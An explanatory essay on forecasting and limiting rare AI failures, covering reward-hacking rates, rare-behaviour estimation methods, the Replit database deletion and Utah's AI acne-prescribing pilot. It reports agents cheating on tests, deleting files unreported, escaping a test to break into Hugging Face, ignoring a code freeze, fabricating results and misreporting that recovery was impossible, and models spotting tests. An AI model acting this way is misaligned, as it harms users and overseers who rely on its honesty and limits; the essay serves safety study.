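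Ross and colleagues proposed a training method called DAgger. The learner first copies an expert. It then acts on its own, and the expert labels the correct action for each state the learner reached. The developers add these labels to the training data, retrain the learner, and repeat the process. DAgger worked better than earlier methods in a kart-racing game and a version of Super Mario Bros.

If the learner has an error rate of e in the states it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most ueT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. When u is 1, the limit in the example is 0.1 instead of 10. But u is small only when the expert can recover from the mistake, as when a car drifts towards the kerb. If one wrong action can ruin all 100 steps, as when the car goes into a ravine, u is 100 and the limit is 10 again. *Toward the Fundamental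 Limits of Imitation Learning* accordingly finds that asking the expert for more labels cannot beat plain copying in the worst case.

### How often current agents cheat

AI agents that write software or manage files combine both problems. They take many steps, and developers often judge the result by an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. The check is a proxy for the work, so an agent can sometimes pass it without doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking or cheating.

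The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports how often 20 models cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, described in Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a file of about 9 gigabytes that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. The figures below for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

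| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

For the models that cheat most, cheating in these scenarios is an ordinary failure that a developer could find quickly. The rare-situation problem concerns the models that cheat least, and an average over 25 scenarios doesn't show how their cheating is distributed. A rate of about 4% could mean occasional cheating in every scenario, or constant cheating in one and none in the other 24. Gray Swan also chose the scenarios, so the percentages don't measure how often users encounter cheating in everyday work.

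The measured rate also depends on how carefully someone looks. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 22 models on 23 hacking exercises from an established benchmark. Without instructions against cheating, the models cheated in 37.1% of their successful runs, for example by looking up published solutions. One earlier audit had reported cheating in 0.3% of logs, and another in 3.4% of successful runs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an action as cheating if it breaks an explicit rule or goes outside the task's permitted scope. It uses a language model to review every run, and treats its figures as lower bounds because the reviewer may miss some cases.

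Cheating can also become more harmful without becoming more frequent, and a table of cheating rates would not show the change because it counts every cheating run equally. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that more capable models could find methods that do more damage and are harder to detect. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to a security evaluation.

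When agents work together, one agent's cheating can make others more likely to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Agents that seldom cheated when working alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat succeed. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The 2% rate would therefore underestimate cheating across the whole network once it has started.

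### How well the remedies work

The simplest remedy is to stop optimizing early. Aouad and colleagues' formula roughly estimates how much search the training data can support. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty worked only as early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. Stopping early gives up some real improvement, and the right stopping point depends on how much harm an overrated answer does, which is why it fell from 900 candidates to 40 in the invented example. If errors are heavy-tailed, limiting divergence may offer no protection.

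**Combined scorers.** A developer can also use several reward models and take the lowest score. Suppose two scorers each overrate one answer in 10,000. If their errors are independent, both overrate the same answer only once in 100 million, and best-of-100,000 goes wrong just 0.1% of the time. But if the second scorer also overrates a tenth of the answers that the first overrates, the shared errors occur once in 100,000 answers, and best-of-100,000 goes wrong 63% of the time. Scorers trained on the same data probably share many errors. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), cited by Aouad and colleagues, concluded that combining reward models reduces the problem without eliminating it.

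A related approach is to lower the scores of answers that are unfamiliar to the reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that quality under ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, but kept improving with this kind of adjustment. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) favours a softer version of best-of-n, which does not always pick the top-scoring answer. Penalizing unfamiliar answers assumes that errors occur mostly on those answers, so it offers less protection against familiar kinds of answers that the reward model overrates.

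Telling agents not to cheat helps, but it doesn't work on every model. In Kouremetis's tests, the strictest instructions cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under them. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure. Rejecting cheats was less effective in Vaid's experiments, where 34% of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw.

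**Retraining on discovered errors.** Developers can add overrated answers to the reward model's training data with the correct labels. If they fix nine-tenths of such answers in the invented example, the remaining ones occur once in 100,000, and developers would have to search ten times as many answers to find one as often as before. If they do search that many, they lose the entire gain. Retraining can also miss close variants of an error, as it did with KataGo's rings.

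Search can at least help developers find errors to fix. In the invented example, someone would have to read 10,000 random answers to have a 63% chance of seeing an overrated one. Ranking 10,000 answers by score and reading only the top one gives the same chance. The reader still has to recognize that this answer is bad, which may be hard when the reward model learned from people's preferences and overrates the same answers people do.

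## Forecasting rare language-model behaviour from small tests

Searching for bad answers can show a developer that they exist, but not how often users will get them. Ordinary testing doesn't show this either if the answers are rare enough. A behaviour that occurs once in a million queries has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 queries, but it would occur about 2,500 times a day in a service that handles 2.5 billion queries a day. ChatGPT received about that many messages a day in mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*.

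Showing with 95% confidence that a behaviour occurs less than once in a million queries would take three million test queries without a failure, by the rule of three. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate how often a behaviour occurs from tests too small for it to appear. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested such methods on small models. Searching for inputs that produce the rare output, then correcting for the search, gave the best estimates. Extrapolating from the model's internal scores was less accurate, but still better than plain sampling. A follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), covers outputs that occur between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs.

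### Extrapolating from the ten worst queries

A chatbot's answers to the same request vary, so a model that nearly always refuses may comply once in 10,000 tries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour the query's *elicitation probability*, p. Even when a model refuses every request in a test, p might be one in a billion for one request and one in a hundred for another, and these differences show how close the model came to failing.

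The forecast has five steps:

1. Collect m test queries, say 1,000, and estimate p for each.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. About one query in 1,000 scores as high as the top one, and about ten in 1,000 score as high as the tenth.
4. Plot the logarithm of those shares against the scores, and fit a straight line.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use. Converting the score at that point back to a probability gives the forecast Q(n), the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches.

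The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, for which this plot is nearly straight at high scores. They give reasons for this assumption but don't prove it.

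The line means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the method halves it again for each further tenfold increase in n. It forecasts 10⁻² for one query in 10,000, 10⁻¹ for one in 100,000 and about 0.3 for one in a million. Although the worst query in the test would elicit the behaviour only once in 10,000 tries, a large service should expect some queries that elicit it about a third of the time.

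Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities. The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, and its forecast is Q(n). The *behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. In the example it is one in 100,000 for a threshold of 10%. The *aggregate risk* is the chance that the behaviour appears at least once when the model answers each of the n queries once:

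1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

A model can be likely to produce a rare behaviour at least once even if no single query is likely to elicit it. If each of 500,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting the behaviour, the probability that at least one does is 99.3%.

### How large the errors were

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts by having a model without the usual safeguards write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. Each query was designed to extract a key fact. The team calculated how likely each of four models was to reply with one particular sentence containing that fact, which takes much less computation than sampling thousands of answers. They then used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

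They compared the results with a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. They measured error as the average absolute difference between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and the true value, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. The table also converts each error to a factor.

| Forecast | Error, extreme-value fit | Error, log-normal fit |
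|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, dangerous substances | 1.672 (47 times) | 2.371 (235 times) |
| Behaviour frequency, dangerous substances | 0.800 (6 times) | 3.655 (4,500 times) |
| Aggregate risk, dangerous substances | 1.286 (19 times) | 2.523 (330 times) |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choices | 0.057 (1.1 times) | 0.119 (1.3 times) |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choices | 1.046 (11 times) | 4.097 (12,500 times) |

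For the last two rows, the team asked the model two-option questions, such as whether it would resist being shut down, under many sets of background instructions.

With an error of 1.672, a forecast of one in a million could easily mean a true risk of one in 21,000 or one in 47 million. Such a forecast is useful only if it is far below the highest worst-query risk the developer will accept. If that limit is one in 10,000, a forecast of one in a billion is reassuring, but one in 100,000 is not.

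The errors were also uneven. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the worst-query forecasts for dangerous substances were within a factor of ten. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28% missed by an average factor of at least 2,500. With 1,000 test queries, the average miss fell to a factor of 16 to 29, depending on the number of queries in deployment. The extreme-value fit underestimated the risk in 34% of cases and the log-normal fit in 72%. This difference matters because an underestimate can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

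In a more realistic test, the team sampled at least 100 full answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained the key fact. The error for worst-query risk fell to 0.17 on a logarithmic scale, meaning that forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the worst query in use would be no worse than the worst in the test gave an error of 0.47, or a factor of about three. But elicitation probabilities that show up in a few hundred samples are fairly large, which leaves less room for error on this scale.

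None of these tests extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. Going from 1,000 test queries to one day of ChatGPT use in 2025 would mean extrapolating by a factor of 2.5 million. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far, but checking this would take millions or billions of queries.

### Estimating tiny probabilities cheaply

The probability of one fixed sentence leaves out other wordings that give the same information. Sampling full answers avoids this problem but takes far too long when harmful answers are very rare. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate how often they occur with less computation.

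A test that takes one answer per query can miss many harmful requests that a model will sometimes comply with. Researchers gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get round the safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most predictable answer, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it complied at least once with 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant model, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

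Angell and colleagues used *importance sampling* to estimate these small probabilities with fewer samples. They made an altered copy of each model by weakening a pattern of internal activity that leads it to refuse. The copy gives harmful answers much more often, so a few hundred samples include many of them. They gave each harmful answer a weight equal to the probability that the original model would write it divided by the probability that the copy would. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of answers sampled.

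Suppose the copy gives 250 harmful answers in 500 tries, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to write each of them. Each harmful answer has a weight of 1/5,000, so the original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is 250 × 1/5,000 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of including no harmful ones.

If the copy is altered too much, it mostly writes answers that the original would almost never give, and the estimate can depend on a few answers with large weights. The team therefore blended the copy's word choices with the original's, or let the copy write only the opening words, and used an automatic search to choose the settings.

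The estimates agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. This check works only for probabilities large enough to show up in 10,000 samples. Some estimates are far smaller, such as five in a trillion for one request to the model Phi-4, and no practical amount of ordinary sampling could confirm them. The method also requires access to the model's weights and depends on another AI model to judge which answers are harmful.

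### The worst of n new queries

Angell and colleagues then had the chatbot Grok-3 rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective; it refused to rewrite the other four. Small changes in wording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewrites. The team confirmed the general effect by ordinary sampling. Within 100 answers, Llama-3.1-8B complied at least once with 11% of a sample of original requests and with 61% of the worst rewrites of those requests.

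A single query therefore reveals little about the risk from similar ones, but many queries together can support a forecast. Let F(τ) be the share of queries whose probability of a harmful answer is at most τ. If n new queries are independent draws from the same distribution, the chance that all of them stay at or below τ is F(τ)ⁿ. The chance that the worst one exceeds τ is therefore

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If 1% of queries exceed the threshold, the worst of 100 new queries will exceed it with a probability of 63%.

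The team estimated F from a random 30% of the 7,725 rewritten requests and used it to predict the worst cases among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate at several thresholds. But if the split was random over individual rewrites, as the description suggests, nearly every original request had rewrites in both groups. In that case, the test shows that the method can predict the effect of rewording familiar requests, which is easier than predicting the effect of new requests.

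The formula also cannot extrapolate when F comes directly from the test. If none of the roughly 2,300 test queries exceeds τ, the measured F(τ) is 1, and the forecast is zero for any n. By the rule of three, up to 0.13% of queries could still exceed τ. At that rate, the worst of 1,000 new queries would have a 73% chance of exceeding it. Jones and colleagues' line can extrapolate beyond the test if the tail is straight. Angell and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by replacing the probability of a fixed sentence with their own estimates of p.

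### When the test lacks a kind of query

These results suggest that a rare behaviour can sometimes be forecast before it happens. However, both forecasts assume that the queries in use will resemble those in the test. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested Jones and colleagues' method on real prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations. The behaviour to be forecast was starting a reply with an offensive word. The method underestimated the worst case for all eleven models they tried.

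Such underestimates can happen when a test misses a rare and unusually dangerous kind of query. In another of their experiments, 0.32% of the prompts came from an automated attack. A test of 44 prompts would include none of these 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 prompts would include at least one 94% of the time. When the test includes none, the line is fitted only to milder prompts. Jones and colleagues may have avoided this problem because all their queries about a given substance came from one model following one set of instructions, so those queries were probably more alike than real prompts.

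Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself to make the forecast more accurate. On the toxic prompts, this reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 while barely changing the model's other behaviour. They have tried it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

A change in what users ask is harder to handle. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two collections of queries can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have very different worst cases once the number of queries is large enough. People also find new uses for a model as it improves, which earlier tests will not have covered.

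Hostile users break the assumption deliberately, as the Go attacker did with rare positions. They can also repeat a query. A query that works on average once in 1,000 tries has a 63% chance of working at least once if sent 1,000 times. Jones and colleagues' forecasts for dangerous substances cover only attackers who don't adapt to the model's answers. A forecast for adaptive attackers would need test queries from people or programs that try as hard as the attackers do.

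### Replaying real conversations

A developer with many users can reduce the mismatch between tests and real use by testing on users' past conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An AI grader measured how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and after the release the team compared these rates with the rates in real use.

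Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Differences between the test software and the real service explained most of the largest errors. Without those differences, changes in what users asked would have put the forecasts off by a factor of at most about 2.5. But these were successive versions of one product, and Williams and colleagues warn that users could have different conversations with a model that has substantially new abilities.

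For GPT-5.4, the replay was no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did better mainly for behaviours whose rates changed, which are the cases where a developer most needs a warning. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

Replays also make it harder for a model to recognize a test and behave differently. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of conversations from each type of traditional test as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

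Replaying conversations gives more accurate forecasts than extrapolation, but those forecasts are for much more common behaviours. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations likely to lead to failures, then correcting for the uneven selection, as in importance sampling.

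### Rare outputs that do little harm

These methods estimate how often a behaviour occurs, but not how much harm it does. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probability of extremely long answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 queries and without access to the models' weights. The method keeps the queries that produced the longest answers, generates variations on them, and repeats. If each round keeps the top tenth, three rounds reach answers so long that only one query in 1,000 would produce them.

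The main harm from such an answer is wasted computing. Eshra and colleagues also generated their queries from a mathematical distribution over word fragments, and they say the resulting probabilities are not estimates of how often real users would see the behaviour.

Calculator hacking misleads users about how the model got an answer, but the answer may still be right. Even some of the outputs about dangerous substances would do little harm. One of Jones and colleagues' target sentences describes a danger that household cleaner labels warn about, so it would give an attacker almost no new information.

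At ChatGPT's 2025 volume, a behaviour that occurs once in 10 million queries would happen about 250 times a day. If each occurrence wasted a dollar of computing, OpenAI could reasonably ignore the $250 daily loss. But if one occurrence in 1,000 gave somebody working instructions for a weapon they could not otherwise have made, somebody would receive such instructions about every four days.

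## Limiting the damage of rare errors: deleted databases and AI prescriptions

One reply to the worry about rare errors is that most of them do little damage, because somebody notices and undoes the mistake and the developer retrains the system so that it doesn't happen again. A mathematical argument supports this under certain conditions, and whether those conditions hold depends heavily on what people allow an AI system to do. Coding agents meet them only some of the time. Utah has tried to create them deliberately for an AI that prescribes acne cream.

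### When no single decision matters much

In Christiano's low-stakes setting, no small number of decisions can do much harm, so people care only about a system's average behaviour over long periods.

The most damage that one decision can do is called ρ (the Greek letter rho). It is the difference in outcome between the best and worst things the system could do at a given moment, assuming that it behaves perfectly afterward. Lasting consequences count in full, so deleting a database is ruinous unless there is a good backup.

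The system can learn from a mistake after a delay of k decisions. If k is 100, the developers can train the system on the outcome of one decision in time for the hundredth decision after that one.

The aim is to guarantee that, over T decisions, the total loss compared with a system that acts as it should grows no faster than ρk√T. The total keeps rising, but the average loss per decision, ρk/√T, falls as the system gains experience. The table ignores constant factors and sets k at 100.

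| Decisions made | Limit on average loss if ρ is $100 | Limit on average loss if ρ is $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $100 | $10 million |
| 1 million | $10 | $1 million |
| 100 million | $1 | $100,000 |

In the middle column, the limit starts out no better than assuming that every decision goes as badly as possible, then becomes low enough to be reassuring. The right-hand column applies if even one decision could cost $10 million, even when all the others could cost at most $100 each. The limit is useless there, because adding up the worst possible losses from a million such decisions gives an average of about $110 per decision, far below the formula's limit of $1 million.

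A developer who knew which decision was the expensive one could hand it to a person, and the $10 limit would again apply to the rest. Much of the practical work of limiting damage is finding such decisions or preventing them from arising.

The square root comes from online learning theory, the study of systems that learn while in use. After each decision, the developers adjust the system towards what would have worked better. Small adjustments make it slow to adapt, and large ones make it overreact to chance. If the size of an adjustment is η, then over T decisions slow adaptation adds roughly 1/η to the total loss and overreaction adds roughly η × T. Setting η to 1/√T makes both amounts √T, so over a million decisions each adds about 1,000 units of loss instead of a million.

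This argument doesn't require anyone to foresee rare situations. The system may handle a new one badly for a while, but retraining corrects the system before the losses add up to much. Distribution shift then costs some money but doesn't threaten a disaster.

### What the argument needs

Somebody has to be able to tell good decisions from bad ones, including decisions whose effects take years to appear. Retraining also has to work. The proofs cover convex problems, which are shaped like a single bowl, so every step downhill leads towards the best answer. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem. Christiano expects similar behaviour there and says the experiments he knows of broadly agree, but this hasn't been proved.

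The system must also be unable to do anything drastic before retraining corrects it, such as corrupting its own training or taking control of resources. The delay must be short too. Because k counts decisions rather than days, it can be enormous for a busy service. A system that makes a million decisions a day and is updated once a month has a k of 30 million. At $100 a decision, it could lose $3 billion before its first correction. For Waymo's school bus problem, the delay was about half a year.

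Christiano does not expect the setting to hold in general. He proposed it as the easier part of a larger problem that also includes handling catastrophes. He also points out that decisions that each matter little can still add up to a terrible outcome. If people can't understand what AI systems are doing, things could get worse in thousands of small steps that retraining wouldn't correct, because nobody would recognize any of them as a mistake.

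### The database that came back

Mistakes in software seem likely to have low stakes, since programmers keep old versions of nearly everything. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. According to Fortune (2025), he had declared a "code and action freeze", a common precaution in which nobody changes a live system. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he had also told the agent not to change code without permission, and SFist (2025) mentions a standing instruction to show him every proposed change first.

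Tom's Hardware reports that on the ninth day, Lemkin discovered that the agent had deleted a live database. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such cases, the agent had also reportedly fabricated data and test results.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and the data was gone for good. Vanlightly, a software engineer who wrote about the case, notes that Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered his data. The Stack found that Replit's introductory documentation described the rollback feature as covering database changes.

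The best-known disaster involving a coding agent turned out to be reversible, which supports the reply. But recovery was less certain than that suggests. A backup helps only if someone knows it exists and uses it in time, and here the most readily available source of advice was the agent that had caused the damage. A user who trusted the agent more might have started rebuilding the records by hand.

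The freeze was only an instruction, so the agent could still delete the live database if it didn't comply. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". SFist reports that the company then separated the databases used for development from those used in production, and improved its rollback. Neither change relies on the agent being more obedient. After the separation, an agent working on the development side can issue the same mistaken command and destroy only a practice copy. In the terms of the low-stakes setting, the repair lowers ρ without changing the error rate.

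### The few errors that nobody can undo

Even with very good backups, most of the expected harm can come from the rare deletions that can't be undone. Suppose a company's agents sometimes delete data by mistake. In 99% of cases, restoring the data costs $1,000 in staff time. In the other 1%, no usable copy exists and the company loses $1 million. The average deletion then costs $10,990, and the unrecoverable ones account for 91% of that. Since almost every deletion the company's engineers see is a minor nuisance, they might reasonably conclude that deletions are nothing to worry about.

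Recovery also depends on where the mistake happens. A few days after the Replit incident, Vanlightly came across a case in which Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted the files of a man who was only experimenting with it. Replit keeps checkpoints for its customers, but someone running an agent on a personal computer may have to rely on backups.

Some actions can't be undone. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test and into Hugging Face, a backup would not have repaired the harm. If an intruder copies a private file, changing every password won't make its contents secret again. The harm also falls on an outside organization that did not choose what the agents could do and may not know about the experiment. Restricting what an agent may do limits the damage only if the agent can't get around the restriction, and these agents got around theirs.

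### Twice the output, no more reverts

Spectacular failures are weak evidence of how often coding agents cause trouble in ordinary work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It follows 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief ordered in June 2025 that output be doubled using AI. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time AI was writing about 90% of them.

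The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, when one would expect it to rise if the extra code had been bad. He and colleagues also found that in the week or two after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than to open a new feature. This is decent evidence that most errors were either caught beforehand or minor enough to live with.

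The number of reverts per developer still rose about 1.4-fold at the usage levels of April 2026, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. For rare disasters, the number of harmful changes matters more than their share of all changes. If one change in 100,000 destroyed something important, a team of 250 developers would have a disaster on average about every 19 months at the old pace and every nine months at the new one. These disasters would barely affect the revert rate at either pace. He and colleagues caution that the revert rate misses defects and incidents, and they conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

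Reverting a code change restores the old code but doesn't undo what the new code did while it was running. If the new code wiped a customer table, the table is still empty after the revert. Similarly, stopping its faulty trading program did not bring back the money Knight Capital had lost.

### Fewer people reading the changes

The doubling strained the people who were supposed to catch mistakes, because each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Reviewers approved most of the extra changes without commenting.

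*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern more widely, in the code of 224 organizations, most of them prominent AI developers. People usually reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of about eight percentage points. By June 2026, human comments per line had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for the rest, so reviewers were reading everything less closely.

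*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found a more encouraging trend in another set of projects. The share of agents' changes merged without review fell from over 50% to roughly 12% by February 2026, close to the share for human authors. Projects that skipped reviews seemed to choose by risk, merging 69% of agents' changes to tests without review but only 25% of their bug fixes.

Sorting actions by risk makes sense because human attention is scarce. If one agent action in 1,000 could do permanent damage, a person who reviews only those actions has time to think about each, but a person who reviews all 1,000 will soon approve them without thinking. However, dangerous actions don't always look different from safe ones. The same delete command can clear a temporary folder or erase a company's customer records. Sorting commands by what they can reach is more dependable than sorting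 them by their apparent purpose, which is a good reason to separate production from development, as Replit did.

Such barriers have a drawback, because the agent's work is useless until somebody changes the production system. A company moving its entire database can rehearse on a copy and have two people approve the final command, but it can't make the move low-stakes by retraining the agent afterwards.

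### Utah's acne pilot

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah that lets an AI issue new prescriptions for acne. The company describes it as the first in the United States to have a state regulator's authorization. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports that getting a treatment plan takes 10 to 15 minutes. Patients then check in weekly, and anyone who isn't improving goes to a human clinician, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

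The AI may choose only from mild first-line treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* rules out oral drugs, including hormonal treatments and isotretinoin, the acne medicine once sold as Accutane. The software must also block or refer some patients, including those who are under 18, are pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne.

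Doctors' supervision loosens in stages. For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently approve each prescription before it goes out. For patients 101 to 500, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week. (KSL says this second stage covers about 500 patients, which would make about 600 in all.) From then on, a doctor checks at least 10% of each month's prescriptions, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the AI has passed to a person. To move to the next stage, the company must have at least 95% agreement between the AI and the doctors, no serious adverse events, and written permission from the state.

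### What 500 patients can reveal

Reviewing 500 cases works well for finding common faults but poorly for rare ones. The table gives the chance that a problem turns up at least once.

| How often the problem occurs | In the first 100 patients | In the first 500 | In 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 500 | 18% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 5% | 22% | 99% |
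| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 63% |

If none of the 500 patients is harmed, the true harm rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or one patient in 167, by the rule of three. A problem that affects one patient in 2,000 would most likely not appear during the stages in which doctors see every case, and would then affect about five of the next 10,000 patients.

The later sampling offers limited protection against problems that cause no symptoms a patient would report, because these come to light only if a doctor draws an affected case. With a 10% sample, the chance of drawing at least one such case among 10,000 patients is about 39%, and the doctor still has to recognize the problem. A doctor reviews all the problems that patients do report.

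The 95% target permits 25 disagreements in 500 cases and, like any average, counts a disagreement over two similar creams the same as a missed pregnancy. Utah partly fixes this by also requiring the AI to catch every "hard stop", a condition that obliges it to block a patient. But testing this requires enough patients with those conditions. If 2% of applicants were pregnant (an invented figure), 500 applicants would include about ten. Catching all ten would be consistent with a long-run miss rate as high as 26%.

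Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. If those cases resembled real patients and produced no serious errors, they would suggest a serious error rate below about one in 3,300. But he gave no error count, and recorded cases can't include a patient who misunderstands a question in the app.

### Why the list protects more than the review

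The list of permitted drugs protects the ten-thousandth patient as well as the first, even when neither the AI nor a doctor has noticed anything unusual. Remote assistance can help a robotaxi only after the car detects something odd, but a program that is blocked from prescribing isotretinoin stays blocked even in situations nobody imagined.

According to Pharmacy Times, isotretinoin can cause birth defects and, in serious cases, depression. American regulators run a programme to prevent its use during pregnancy. In an invented example, the worst error with isotretinoin causes 10,000 units of harm, the worst error with a cream causes 10, and one patient in 2,000 gets a badly wrong prescription. Among 10,000 patients, five such errors would cause 50,000 units of harm if isotretinoin were on the list of drugs the AI could prescribe.

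Doctors would review the first 500 patients and a tenth of the other 9,500, or 1,450 people. If we generously assume that they undo all the harm in every case they review, even those they see afterwards, this removes 14.5% of the harm and leaves 42,750 units. Taking the dangerous drug off the list, without any review, leaves 50 units.

This somewhat understates the value of the review, because finding one error can lead to a repair that protects everyone afterwards. That benefit is large when a fault affects one patient in 20, and it's the best argument for having two doctors check the first 100 cases. A fault that affects one in 2,000 is usually repaired too late, if at all. Through review, the state could also discover that a drug should not have been on the list. Still, the list does more than the review to limit rare harm.

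The list and the reporting rules also correspond to the two quantities in the low-stakes setting. The list lowers ρ, and the reporting rules lower k because the company must tell the state about any severe adverse event within 24 hours and immediately return to having doctors review everything. Liability gives the company a reason to comply. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids terms of service that disclaim responsibility for medical harm and bars the company from using the arrangement for any service outside its approved proposal.

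### What a list cannot prevent

A list limits the harm of giving the wrong treatment, but not the harm of missing the right one. If the AI mistakes an early skin cancer for a stubborn pimple, the cream may be harmless, but the weeks of delay may not be. The weekly check-ins offer some protection if the patient keeps answering them. It is hard to say whether the AI leaves such a patient better or worse off, because without it they might have seen a dermatologist sooner or not at all.

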